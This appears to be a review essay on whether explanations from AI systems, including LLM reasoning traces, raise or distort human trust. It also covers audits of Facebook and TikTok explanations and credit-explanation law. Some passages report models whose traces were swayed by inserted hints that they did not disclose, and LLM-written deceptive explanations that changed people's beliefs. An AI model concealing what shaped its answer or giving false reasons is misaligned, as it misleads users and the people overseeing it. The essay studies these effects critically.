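Kizilcec concludes that some transparency restores the trust of disappointed students and that too much destroys it again. The effect of the information depended on whether students were disappointed (p = .035), but information had no significant effect across all students (p = .42). Explaining the procedure closed the gap in trust between disappointed students and the others. Of the 1.18-point change, 0.70 came from disappointed students trusting more and 0.48 from the others trusting less.

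The rise of 0.70 points is also uncertain. Judging from the test statistics, about half of the students in the first and third groups appear to have been disappointed. If the same was true of the second group, the 95% interval for the rise is about −0.1 to 1.5. The later fall of 0.95 points is somewhat clearer, with an interval of about 0.1 to 1.8.

The procedural text combined useful information with jargon. A student who has just received a bad grade would want to know that the algorithm corrects for harsh markers. Few students could have learned anything from the name of the statistical method, but the name may have made the correction sound more rigorous. Testing a version without the jargon would have shown whether the jargon contributed to the rise in trust. One of the four trust questions was about how well students understood the grading, so a text that only made them feel better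 informed could have raised the score.

The original marks, in contrast, were relevant. Students could see from them how their peers had judged the work and how the algorithm had changed the result, which gave them something specific to object to. The third version is therefore evidence that relevant detail can lower trust, but not that surplus detail does. Trust may have fallen because students could judge the grade better, or because seeing the marks upset them again.

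#### Personality and comfort with technology

In *The Drawback of Insight*, Pias, Akter and colleagues (2024) found that both placebic and detailed explanations were associated with lower agreement among some people. About 225 Americans looked at 60 blurred photographs, each with a label from a simulated AI classifier, and rated their agreement with the label from 1 to 7. Of the 60 labels, 48 were correct. One group saw only the label, such as "This is a trophy." A second group also read a placebic explanation, "because it looks like a trophy". A third group read a detailed explanation, that the object had a gold-colored cup and a white square base.

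The paper reports no overall rise in agreement from placebic explanations. The effect of an explanation varied with the person. People who were less comfortable with technology agreed more with bare labels than with labels that came with either kind of explanation. So did people high in neuroticism, the tendency to experience unpleasant emotions such as anxiety. People low in neuroticism agreed with the labels about equally in all three groups.

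The amount of detail made little difference to this pattern. For each extra point of comfort with technology, the effect of a detailed explanation on agreement rose by 0.27 points and that of a placebic one by 0.21. For each extra point of neuroticism, the two effects fell by 0.13 and 0.15. The differences between the two types of explanation are too small to distinguish from chance, given standard errors of 0.06 to 0.10. The paper's subtitle attributes reduced agreement to detailed explanations, but a six-word placebic explanation was associated with almost the same reduction. Agreement seems to depend on whether any explanation is present, and for these people, having one reduced it.

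Pias and colleagues recommend that designers give no explanations to people who are high in neuroticism and uncomfortable with technology. They treat agreement with the labels as a benefit, but a fifth of the labels were wrong, and the detailed explanations for those were designed to be persuasive. For example, the explanation for a trophy mislabeled as a medal was that it was circular, gold and hanging from a ribbon. The paper does not report agreement separately for right and wrong labels, so the people who agreed less may have been catching more mistakes. Agreeing with a bare label also doesn't mean that someone prefers no explanation.

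### When detail raises trust and when it lowers it

The amount of detail poorly predicts its effect. Detail tends to raise trust when it looks competent and people cannot tell whether it is relevant to their question, as with the bar-exam charts. It tends to lower trust when people notice a flaw in it or when it draws their attention to a result they dislike.

Visible errors have the clearest effect, as with the meaningless highlighting on pictures of cats and dogs. In the video experiment in *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2020), people agreed with the system most when its explanations were accurate, and poor explanations led them to reject its answer even when it was right. They noticed the problem, since they also rated the poor explanations as less useful.

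Detail can also affect how people respond without changing their average agreement. *XAI in Automated Fact-Checking?* (2023) compared five kinds of explanation with a control group and found similar average agreement in all of them. People's answers varied significantly less with two of the five, SHAP and a similar method called LIME. The paper treats this as a benefit because explanations seem to help people reach a verdict with more confidence. But answers would also become more uniform if an explanation led everyone to the same mistake. The paper also quotes an earlier study by Lai and Tan, who concluded that "additional details including irrelevant ones" can make people follow a machine's predictions more often. Their conclusion concerns reliance, not how much people say they trust the machine.

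Wall and colleagues describe an experiment in which people viewed forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in the United States. Participants most trusted charts with a single line or one shaded range, but these charts led to the worst predictions of the trend. When a chart showed forecasts from several research groups, trust and performance improved as the number of forecasts rose, then levelled off between six and nine. Beyond nine, the charts became hard to use and trust sometimes fell.

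The participants disagreed about what the extra lines meant. One distrusted charts with few lines because the forecasters might not have investigated enough. Another found the charts with many lines "overly busy" and thought a single line conveyed more confidence. Both were judging the quality of the research by how the chart looked.

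## Experiments on explanations written by language models

A language model can write a fluent reason for any answer in seconds, whether the answer is right or wrong. A convincing explanation of a physics problem used to be some evidence that its writer understood physics, but it no longer is. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) reviews earlier experiments in which people found fluent, well-structured output more trustworthy regardless of its accuracy. They also tended to trust answers with references, even invented ones, until they checked the references.

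Language models can therefore easily write plausible explanations, but it is hard to check whether those explanations are faithful to the computation behind them, because readers see only the text. Many current models produce a reasoning trace, which is text that comes before the answer, and people often take it as a record of how the model got there. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tested this by inserting hints into the traces of three models. Across 45,000 samples, the hints reliably changed the answers, so traces do influence what a model concludes. But the models did not report this influence, and nobody could have discovered it by reading their explanations.

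A model's reasoning trace is also a weak guide to whether its answer is right. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) found that most of the errors in one model's traces for competition mathematics were not used to derive the final answer. The errors are hard to find, too. Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) complained that traces were long and repetitive, and they lost track of the reasoning when a model went back to correct itself.

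Users may not see the reasoning trace itself. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) distinguishes the trace from the form in which an interface displays it. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic seem to show users a summary instead of the full text.

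### Exam problems that readers could not check

Palod and colleagues wanted participants to depend on the explanations, so they recruited high school graduates and gave them problems they could follow but mostly could not solve. The problems covered mathematics, physics and chemistry and came from a highly competitive Indian engineering entrance exam. Each participant judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment.

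The experiment had five groups of 25 people. The first saw only the answer, the second also saw the full reasoning trace, and the third saw a summary of the trace. The fourth read a one-sided explanation that another model wrote afterwards to defend the answer. The fifth read arguments for and against the answer.

The rate of overreliance follows from two published figures, accuracy and recall, which is the share of right answers that people accepted. Because half of the answers were wrong, accuracy is the average of recall and the share of wrong answers that people rejected. Therefore

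wrong answers accepted = 1 + recall − 2 × accuracy

For the group that saw only the answer, this gives 1 + 0.609 − 2 × 0.538 = 0.533, or 53%. The paper also reports these rates directly, and they differ from the derived ones by at most about one percentage point.

| What people saw | Recall | Accuracy | Wrong answers accepted (derived) | Wrong answers accepted (printed) | "False trust" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
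| Answer only | 60.9% | 53.8% | 53% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 76.0% | 60.4% | 55% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 64.6% | 56.2% | 52% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| One-sided explanation | 75.0% | 58.3% | 58% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 60.4% | 47% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, because both raise acceptance of the AI's answers "regardless of their correctness". This describes one-sided explanations better than traces. Compared with people who saw only the answer, people who read a trace accepted about 15 percentage points more of the right answers but hardly any more of the wrong ones.

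Every kind of explanation lowered "false trust", which the paper defines as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Yet the paper states that traces and one-sided explanations increased it. A footnote attributes the high false trust among people who saw no explanation to participants' limited knowledge of the subject, but all five groups had limited knowledge.

The data don't firmly support either the paper's interpretation or the opposite one. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so the 95% confidence interval for the difference between two groups is roughly ±14 percentage points, or wider after accounting for repeated judgments by the same person. People accepted more wrong answers when they saw a one-sided explanation, but the increase could easily be due to chance. The clearest difference from the answer-only group was a benefit. People who saw the trace accepted more of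 the right answers, with an interval of about 2 to 28 points.

No group read a placebic explanation, so the experiment cannot separate the presence effect from the content effect.

Participants also rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They called the one-sided explanation helpful 83% of the time and the trace 57% of the time, although the model that wrote the one-sided explanation had not produced the answer. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly, compared with 36% and 67% when they did not. Participants gave the rating after judging the answer, so some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already rejected its conclusion. The difference therefore does not establish that helpful traces mislead people.

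### Arguments for and against

Palod and colleagues propose two-sided explanations as a remedy for misplaced trust. They compare these explanations to peer review, in which a reviewer lists a paper's strengths and weaknesses and someone else decides. People who read both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers. Palod and colleagues say that only this version made people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones than they did with the answer alone, but in their own figures the summary also did both, to a lesser degree.

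A better measure of the remedy is how much more often people accepted right answers than wrong ones. The difference was 6 points with the answer alone and 21 points with either arguments on both sides or the trace. The two-sided arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones no more than the trace did. The 15-point gain over the answer alone may not be real, because its interval runs from about −5 to 34.

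In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025), people rated how plausible answers to everyday commonsense questions were, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). With each answer, they read an argument for it, an argument against it or both, all written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers also put the same questions to 17 language models. The table shows how average ratings for questions about social situations changed, compared with ratings given without any argument.

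| Argument shown | People: right answer | People: wrong answer | OpenAI models: right answer | OpenAI models: wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For | −0.26 | +0.47 | +0.26 | +0.88 |
| Against | −1.39 | −0.49 | −1.70 | −0.74 |
| Both | −0.75 | +0.05 | −0.60 | +0.16 |

People rated right answers 1.76 points above wrong ones when they saw no arguments, but only 0.97 points above when they saw arguments on both sides. On a second set of questions, the gap shrank from 1.94 to 1.46. Two-sided arguments therefore made people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, whereas Palod and colleagues had hoped they would make people better at it.

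The results may differ because of what readers already knew. People rarely need help with common sense, so a fluent argument against an obviously right answer can only do harm. The exam participants knew little to begin with, so a misleading argument could do them less harm. If so, arguments on both sides might help people who cannot judge an answer and mislead those who can, but nobody has tested both groups on the same task. The common-sense experiment also has an imperfect baseline, because the ratings without arguments came from an earlier study with different raters.

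Arguments for a right answer lowered people's ratings of it. Palta and colleagues suggest that people expect a speaker to say no more than necessary. When someone argues that an obvious answer is plausible, listeners may infer that it is not certain. The same assumption that what people say is relevant may explain the appeal of irrelevant neuroscience, but here the extra text made people more doubtful.

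### Advice from a system that lacks a key fact

Overreliance is easiest to see when people know something that the AI does not. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025), 752 people acted as hiring managers. They studied ten past decisions, then predicted whether a fixed formula would hire each new candidate. They made each prediction alone, then again after seeing a recommendation from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and earned 7.5 cents for each correct prediction.

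For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI both received ratings of education and experience. For the next 20, participants also received a rating of personality fit, which had the largest weight in the formula. The researchers told them that the AI did not have this rating.

One group saw only the message "AI is thinking" before the recommendation. A second group read a brief version of the AI's reasoning with one argument, and a third read an extensive version with three arguments for the same recommendation.

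| | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement when both had the same facts | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement when the AI lacked personality fit | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from knowing personality fit | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

When the AI lacked the key fact, reading its reasoning raised agreement by about 4 percentage points (p < .001 for both versions). The effect is less than one extra decision in 20, but it is reliable, and it occurred even though all participants had already made their own decision. Agreement hardly differed between the brief version and the extensive one, which was three times as long. The reported p-values imply that this difference is uncertain by at most about 2.4 points either way, which is fairly good evidence that the extra length adds little.

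Chen and colleagues conclude that displayed reasoning crowds out what people know, because people who read it improved less in accuracy when they learned about personality fit. But these people had also done slightly better in the first half, when following the AI helped, so they had less room to improve. That better start explains part of the difference in the last row. More direct evidence is that people who saw no reasoning reduced their agreement with the AI by 11.5 points once they knew it lacked a fact, while those who read the brief version reduced theirs by only 8.7 points.

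The reasoning could also help people weigh education against experience, and this experiment had no placebic group either.

### Mistakes and gaps in the reasoning

Readers can also miss errors in a model's reasoning. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted errors in explanations of moral judgments. Each of 800 online workers saw one picture with a short description of a situation, a model's verdict on whether the behavior was acceptable, and its reasoning. The reasoning was sound in some versions, while in others it skipped an important step, contradicted itself, or mentioned something that was not in the picture or description. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

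| Reasoning | Said there was an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

About three in five people did not notice the missing step. The true detection rate is probably lower than the remaining two in five, since 15.5% also reported an error where there was none. A missing step resembles the gap in a circular explanation because the reader has to notice that something is absent. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some of the skipped steps may have seemed too obvious to state. A reader who fills in an obvious step has not necessarily made a mistake.

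Contradictions and invented details lowered trust by about a point, so the table does not quite support the paper's summary that people equate trust with agreeing with the verdict, whatever the flaws in the reasoning. People cared about the flaws they noticed, but those who missed an error trusted the system about as much (3.12) as those who had read sound reasoning.

The researchers also varied the tone of the reasoning. When it used words such as "definitely" and "obvious", 40.5% of people reported an error, compared with 47.0% for neutral wording and 50.4% for hedged wording. Park and colleagues conclude that a confident tone suppresses scrutiny. But these percentages appear to include responses to sound reasoning, because the average for flawed reasoning alone would be about 58%. A confident tone may therefore have reduced false alarms as well as correct detections. It did not change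 reported trust. However, *Seeing the reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a study of 68 people, found that cues about certainty raised trust, as did correct reasoning.

The format of the reasoning affects how well people find errors. Lim and colleagues showed 50 people examples of reasoning by OpenAI's GPT-5 in six formats. Some examples contained one planted error. With plain step-by-step reasoning, people located the error 95.5% of the time and raised false alarms on 7.7% of correct examples. When the model wrote a plan before carrying it out, the figures were 57.1% and 19.2%.

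Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer formats that serve them worse, but only two more people chose the plan format as their favorite than chose the plain steps (13 versus 11). The plain steps also got the highest ratings for ease of understanding and for how far people would rely on them, so these ratings matched performance. *Graphionale* (2026) reports a similar mismatch between preference and performance in a larger experiment, in which 204 people read a model's reasons as text or as a diagram. People preferred the format that led to less well-calibrated decisions.

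### Reasons that are false

Language models can also give false reasons on request. Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024), in *Why Would You Suggest That?*, asked 99 people to imagine they were reporters choosing headlines with help from an AI. The suggestions came from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Some came with an explanation, and others with a false one that the researchers had told the model to write. Another version said only that the model had thought carefully about its answer, which is close to a placebic explanation because it gives no reason.

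When people rated the responses one at a time, their trust did not differ significantly between versions (p = .60) and averaged close to 4 out of 5. When they ranked responses side by side, they placed ordinary explanations above false ones, and false ones above the statement about careful thought. Several participants named that statement, or irrelevant information, as a reason for distrust. Irrelevant neuroscience also had a larger effect in experiments where people could compare versions, but here comparison helped people recognize weak explanations.

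Sharma and colleagues conclude that people trust all responses equally when they see them in isolation. The nonsignificant result does not establish equality, and the ratings were not fully isolated, since each person read one response after another. Participants also could not have detected unfaithfulness itself, because they could not see how the model had chosen a headline. The ordinary explanations may not have been faithful either. A model that is told to lie probably writes reasons that fit the headline less well, so the ranking shows that people can recognise a less plausible reason when a better one is beside it.

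#### Deceptive explanations and invalid logic

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) follows up the 2024 experiment on deceptive explanations of news headlines in more detail. It analyses the answers of 589 people. Some saw only the AI's label of each headline as true or false, and others also saw a reason written by OpenAI's GPT-3. Both groups got a mixture of correct and incorrect labels. The table shows average belief in the headlines afterwards, from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), calculated from the published regression.

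| AI's feedback | False headline | True headline |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 1.68 | 3.62 |
| Correct label and reason | 1.61 | 3.77 |
| Wrong label | 2.39 | 2.61 |
| Wrong label and reason | 2.64 | 2.36 |

Most of the change in belief came from the wrong label, which raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.01. Adding a deceptive reason moved belief another 0.25 points in the same directions. The paper gives −0.72 as the added effect on true headlines, but that number is an interaction term and must be combined with three others to get the effect.

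Another 610 people judged trivia statements, and for these, adding reasons to a wrong label had no significant effect beyond that of the label alone. This fits poorly with the idea that explanations matter most when people cannot check the answer, unless trivia is easier to check than news.

Some of the deceptive reasons were logically invalid, meaning they would not support the label even if true. These are the closest to irrelevant detail. For false headlines, belief was about 0.23 points lower after an invalid reason than after a valid one, which cancels nearly all of the increase in belief from a deceptive reason. People seem to have responded to the missing logical link, though nobody asked them whether they had noticed it.

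Danry and colleagues report that invalid logic made no such difference for true headlines, and the estimated effect is close to zero. But the p-value they cite (.13) comes from a test of whether the effect differs between true and false headlines, and that test found no reliable difference. The comparison also uses only 28 headlines with one deceptive reason each, so a few unusual texts could have produced the pattern. The result is still the most relevant one in this group of studies to the claim that any reason will do, and it counts against that claim.

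### Language models as readers

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers use language models to read the explanations instead. In Lukassen and colleagues' experiments on electricity forecasts, OpenAI's GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the explanations and also read them. As readers, they judged which of four size ranges a forecast's error fell into and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

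One of the five experiments used swapped explanations, written for a different week, as a control.

| | No explanation | Swapped | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments | 120 | 240 | 240 |
| Accuracy | 0.450 | 0.458 | 0.479 |
| Average confidence | 3.81 | 3.90 | 3.95 |

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the three conditions. For confidence, the total gain splits into a presence effect and a content effect:

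0.14 = 0.09 + 0.05

Lukassen and colleagues found a clear total gain in confidence from real explanations (p = .002), although adding an explanation to the same data had no significant effect on confidence in their first experiment (p = .62). They conclude that the presence of text raised confidence and its content did not. However, the gain from swapped text just missed significance (p = .051). The difference between real and swapped text was not significant either (p = .12), but the researchers ran no equivalence test on confidence, so this result does not show that content had no effect.

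In that first experiment, technical data had a larger effect than prose. Giving the models the program's accuracy figures and the influence of each input raised their confidence from 3.33 to 3.81 but did not significantly improve their accuracy.

#### What swapping controls for

In the diet-app and Wiski experiments, the empty text was shorter or plainer than the real text. Swapping explanations avoids this problem because the swapped and real explanations are the same set of texts, so they match in length, vocabulary and tone. Researchers also don't have to write a new placebic sentence for every case.

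The disadvantage of a swapped explanation is that it doesn't match its case. A reader who believes it may do worse than with no explanation, which would exaggerate the benefit of real content, and a reader who notices the mismatch may lose trust. Either way, comparing real text with swapped text doesn't measure the same effect as comparing real text with an empty sentence. An experiment with both controls could separate the harm of wrong content from the effect of having no content.

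#### Unreliable forecasts

In their last experiment, Lukassen and colleagues falsified the program's inputs for the 60 test weeks, for example by making past winter consumption look unusually low. The models had to classify each forecast as reliable or unreliable. They recognised 30% of the unreliable forecasts without an explanation but only 15% with one.

The explanations accurately described how the program had used the false inputs. Even a faithful explanation can therefore wrongly reassure a reader if it makes a bad input sound normal.

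The explanations also affected judgments of good forecasts. The models correctly called these reliable 95.0% of the time without an explanation and 98.3% with one. In the statistical analysis, an explanation roughly tripled the odds of a "reliable" verdict for both good and bad forecasts. The explanations seem to have made the models more willing to call any forecast reliable, without making them worse at telling good forecasts from bad. That is still dangerous when failures have serious consequences. The experiment had no swapped explanations, so it cannot show whether the models responded to the content of the explanations.

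#### Why this is not evidence about people

The 240 judgments in each condition came from two readers, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. More judgments from them make the result more certain for those two models but, unlike a larger sample of people, do not make it more likely to hold for other readers. A model's stated confidence is a number in its output and may have little in common with a person's feeling of being sure.

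Lukassen and colleagues suggest that fluent text works as a surface cue, in line with the elaboration likelihood model, which holds that people rely on such cues when they lack the motivation or ability to examine an argument. This explanation is hard to apply to language models, because it's unclear what it would mean for a model to lack motivation. The researchers accept that their results are only analogous to human behavior. They speculate that the effects could be larger in people, who may be more easily swayed by fluency.

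Direct comparisons show that models can be poor substitutes for human raters. In the common-sense experiment by Palta and colleagues, an argument for a right answer lowered the ratings people gave but raised the ratings models gave, so testing only models would have given the wrong direction for the effect on people.

On other tasks, people and models perform similarly. Park and colleagues gave six models their examples of flawed moral reasoning, and the models, like people, detected missing steps less often than contradictions. But the models' performance depended heavily on the instructions. They detected 31% of missing steps when asked a general question about errors and 79% when given a list of error types, with the same rate of false alarms. Agreement between people and models may therefore depend on how researchers word the question.

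Newer models have since replaced GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, so the figures may not hold even for the language models people use now. The experiments with human participants also used texts from outdated models, some as old as GPT-3, and newer models may write more convincing explanations. But those experiments did at least test people, who are the readers the claims are about.

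## Uninformative explanations in deployed systems

Researchers wrote or chose the explanations in nearly all of these experiments, but most people see explanations that a company has written, for example behind a button labeled "Why am I seeing this?" Auditors have compared some of these explanations with what the user or the advertiser had done. On Facebook and TikTok, they found that some explanations gave almost no information and others were misleading or false.

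### Facebook's explanations of ads

Advertisers on Facebook choose an audience by attributes such as an interest in electronic music or having a new baby. *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues, 2018) examined how the site explained these choices to users. A typical explanation gave "one reason" for an ad and added that there "may be other reasons". Users could not check the explanation, because only Facebook and the advertiser knew the chosen attributes.

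The researchers therefore ran their own ads. They first asked colleagues and relatives to install a browser extension that recorded the ads they received and Facebook's explanations. It collected 26,173 ads from 35 people. The researchers then targeted these people with ads suggesting a holiday in Saarbrücken or Nice, and bid about three times the recommended price so that the ads would appear. Of their 135 campaigns, 96 reached at least one person with the extension. Some campaigns tested several things at once.

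| What the researchers chose | What Facebook's explanation showed | Campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Two or three attributes | Only one of them | 79 |
| Two attributes of the same type | The one that more users had | 23 |
| People without a certain attribute | No mention of the exclusion | 3 |
| An attribute from the data broker Acxiom | Acxiom's name, but not the attribute | 3 |
| No location | The user's own location, as a possible reason | 65 |

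Showing one attribute out of three may be sensible, since a full list could overwhelm people, but Facebook seems to have chosen the less informative ones. Andreou and colleagues point out that an attribute shared by 1% of users is more informative than one shared by 90%, yet the more common attribute appeared in all 52 explanations that tested this. When the attributes were of different types, Facebook always chose a demographic one over an interest or a behavior, although earlier research suggests that people often find behavioral data more sensitive.

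An advertiser could exploit these rules by combining a sensitive attribute with a nearly universal one of the same type, such as using Facebook on a mobile device, which applied to 2 billion people. The user would then see a true reason that explains almost nothing. Andreou and colleagues warn of this trick but do not report any advertiser using it.

The added location is a different kind of failure. Users read that the advertiser might want to reach people living in Saarbrücken, for example, when the researchers had not chosen a location. Andreou and colleagues call this misleading rather than incorrect, because Facebook said only that the location "may" have played a part. They did not believe Facebook was misleading people on purpose.

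Facebook also had a page that listed the interests it had inferred about each user, with a reason for each. Of 9,929 such reasons, 97% were too vague for users to know which action had led to the inference. Most mentioned a liked page or a clicked ad without naming it. Another 785 attributed the interest only to "what you do on Facebook", with likes and clicks as examples. That wording is close to placebic for anyone who already knows that Facebook uses their activity.

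A sample of 35 people is enough to show that the explanations could omit reasons or add false ones, but too small to estimate how often this happened to Facebook's users in general. The audit is also old, and Meta, which owns Facebook, has since given AI a larger role in choosing who sees an ad. If an advertiser specifies very little, even a complete and accurate list of its choices will not explain why the ad reached a particular person.

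### TikTok's explanations of videos

TikTok began explaining its recommendations in December 2022. The magazine Dazed reported that a question mark icon would show users the reasons. In an announcement quoted in the Pixel Envy blog post *TikTok to Begin Showing Users Why a Video Was Recommended to Them*, TikTok said it aimed to help people understand why it had recommended a particular video.

In *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024) used sockpuppets, automated accounts that researchers control, to test TikTok's explanations of its feed. They knew everything each account had done, so they could compare TikTok's explanations with the account's behavior.

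*WhichTok?* (2026), a comparison of tools for collecting TikTok data, summarises the eight reasons TikTok gave for showing a video. Five refer to the user's actions: sharing, commenting on, liking or watching similar videos, or following a particular account. The other three are that the video is recent, that it is popular in the user's country, and that it has a length the user tends to like.

Mousavi and colleagues found that TikTok always included some generic reasons, such as "This video is popular in your country". A viewer may not have known that the video was popular, so this reason is not strictly placebic. But many other videos are popular in the same country, so it does not explain why TikTok picked this one.

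The personal reasons were more specific but often wrong. One account had never commented on anything, yet TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it recommended to that account. That figure covers only one reason and one account, but Mousavi and colleagues also report that many explanations did not fit what the accounts had done.

Real users would have trouble noticing such errors. Someone who comments now and then would probably accept the reason, even if their comments had played no part in the recommendation. The audit can prove that an explanation is false but not that it is faithful, because a reason can match an account's behavior without being the reason TikTok chose the video.

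These results may not describe TikTok today. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that earlier audits of the platform's recommendations were hard to reproduce and that their findings often held only for a short time. *WhichTok?* is from August 2026, but it reuses Mousavi and colleagues' list of reasons without retesting them.

In *When 'For You' Isn't for You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that marking videos "Not Interested" was the most effective explicit way for TikTok users to get rid of an unwanted topic, but that TikTok had made the option hard to find. Once accounts stopped using it, the topic came to dominate many of their feeds again. Even an accurate explanation of a recommendation would be of limited use to people who cannot easily act on it.

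### Whether the explanations changed anyone's trust

Both audits recorded what the platforms displayed, not how people responded. The sockpuppet accounts had no real users whose trust could be measured. On Facebook, the browser extension collected thousands of explanations automatically, whether or not people clicked the button, so people may have read very few of them.

The diet-app result may not apply to Facebook and TikTok, because the app put its explanation where participants would see it, while users of these platforms have to look for theirs. An uninformative explanation cannot raise trust if nobody opens it, though the button might reassure people that an explanation exists. People who open it may already be suspicious, and so harder to satisfy.

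A platform could test how explanations affect users' trust and behavior by randomly assigning users to see its usual explanations, accurate ones or none. Outside researchers could run a smaller version with a browser extension that changes the explanation text.

### Legal standards for explanations

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects, such as refusing an online credit application. This right probably does not cover most video recommendations.

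In the Court of Justice of the European Union case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet. The company told the customer that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" in calculating the score. In 2019 an Austrian court found that this was not enough for the customer to understand the score. The explanation describes a feature of the method, but nobody could tell from it whether their age or address had counted against them.

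The company gave no further information, and the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the decision, considered the original explanation sufficient. A second Austrian court asked an expert what the company should disclose. The expert's list included the mathematical formula, the customer's value on each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a year of scores from the same calculation so that the customer could check the information.

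The second court then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union how to interpret the GDPR. According to that court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the judges ruled on 27 February 2025 that a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied in a way that lets people understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough. The blog Recent developments in European Consumer Law (2025) adds that a detailed description of every step is also insufficient because it is not concise and intelligible. The judges suggested that a company could tell people how far different data would have changed the result.

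Together, the Austrian decision and the European ruling reject both explanations that give too little information and explanations that are too technical to follow. An expert could still use the formula to check whether a simpler explanation is true. Companies cannot avoid such checks just by claiming a trade secret. They have to give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much of it the customer may see.

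In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit. Regulation B, which implements the Act, does not allow lenders to simply tell applicants that they failed to reach the required credit score. This comes close to a ban on placebic reasons, since people who have been refused credit can guess that their score was too low.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published two circulars on how these rules apply to AI. In the first, the CFPB (2022) confirmed that lenders must give specific reasons even if they use complex algorithms. In the second, the CFPB (2023) concluded that lenders could not pick a reason from the checklist on its sample forms if that reason did not accurately or specifically describe why they had refused.

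The bureau has since withdrawn the first circular, on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). It was one of 67 documents withdrawn that day, by the count of the National Consumer Law Center, or NCLC (2025). The second circular was almost certainly another, since the law firm WBK's *Federal Regulatory Developments* lists "multiple guidance items" on credit denials based on AI among the withdrawals.

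The duty to give specific reasons still stands, because it comes from the Act and the regulation. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Rescinds Dozens of Regulatory Guidance Documents in Major Regulatory Shift* (2025) reports that the bureau regards guidance as generally non-binding and is cutting back enforcement. A lender that sends vague reasons may still be breaking the law, but the bureau is now less likely to pursue it.

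### Deception, accidents and placeholders

A company might use an empty explanation to deceive people, because it doesn't realise the effect, or because it has nothing better to offer yet. Researchers have described all three cases, mostly with hypothetical examples.

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2019) describe deliberately deceptive designs in *Dark Patterns of Explainability, Transparency, and User Control for Intelligent Systems*. In one pattern, information overload, a website announces "We use a naive Bayes classifier for our recommendations" and follows this with pages of technical text. In another, nebulous prioritization, a company writes that a recommendation is based on "factors such as" a few harmless ones and omits sensitive ones such as relationship status. They think a legal duty to explain could lead to more of these designs, much as privacy law led to tedious cookie settings.

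Chromik and colleagues did not test these designs on users. They predict that people will skip long technical explanations, which is plausible for several pages of text. A few technical words may instead make an explanation more satisfying, as jargon did for circular explanations in Cruz and Lombrozo's experiments.

Facebook gives a single reason and notes that there may be others, which looks a lot like nebulous prioritization. But Chromik and colleagues concede that honest designers face the same problem. A system may use hundreds of variables, and listing them all overwhelms people, while listing a few gives a distorted picture. The wording alone therefore cannot show that a company meant to deceive. Internal documents showing that the company chose vague text because it raised trust would be better evidence.

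Companies have a motive to use explanations deceptively. *Monetizing Explainable AI* (2023) warns that they could combine explanations with data about users' biases to encourage unwarranted trust. This motive is a reason to look for deception, but it is not evidence that any particular company has practised it.

Explanations can also have bad effects that designers neither intended nor expected, which Ehsan and Riedl (2021) call pitfalls in *Explainability Pitfalls*. Their example is the food-fetching robot that displayed unlabeled numbers. They showed the numbers in good faith and did not expect people to take them as a sign of intelligence. They also say the numbers increased trust, but the confidence rankings do not support this.

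Ehsan and Riedl do not think good intentions excuse designers, and they note that anyone who learns of a pitfall can turn it into a dark pattern. If a company discovers that an empty sentence raises trust and keeps it for that reason, the effect is deliberate. As a precaution, they recommend explanations that make people think, for example by asking what would happen if some of the facts were different. This resembles the European judges' suggestion about varying a person's data, but Ehsan and Riedl did not test whether such explanations prevent misplaced trust.

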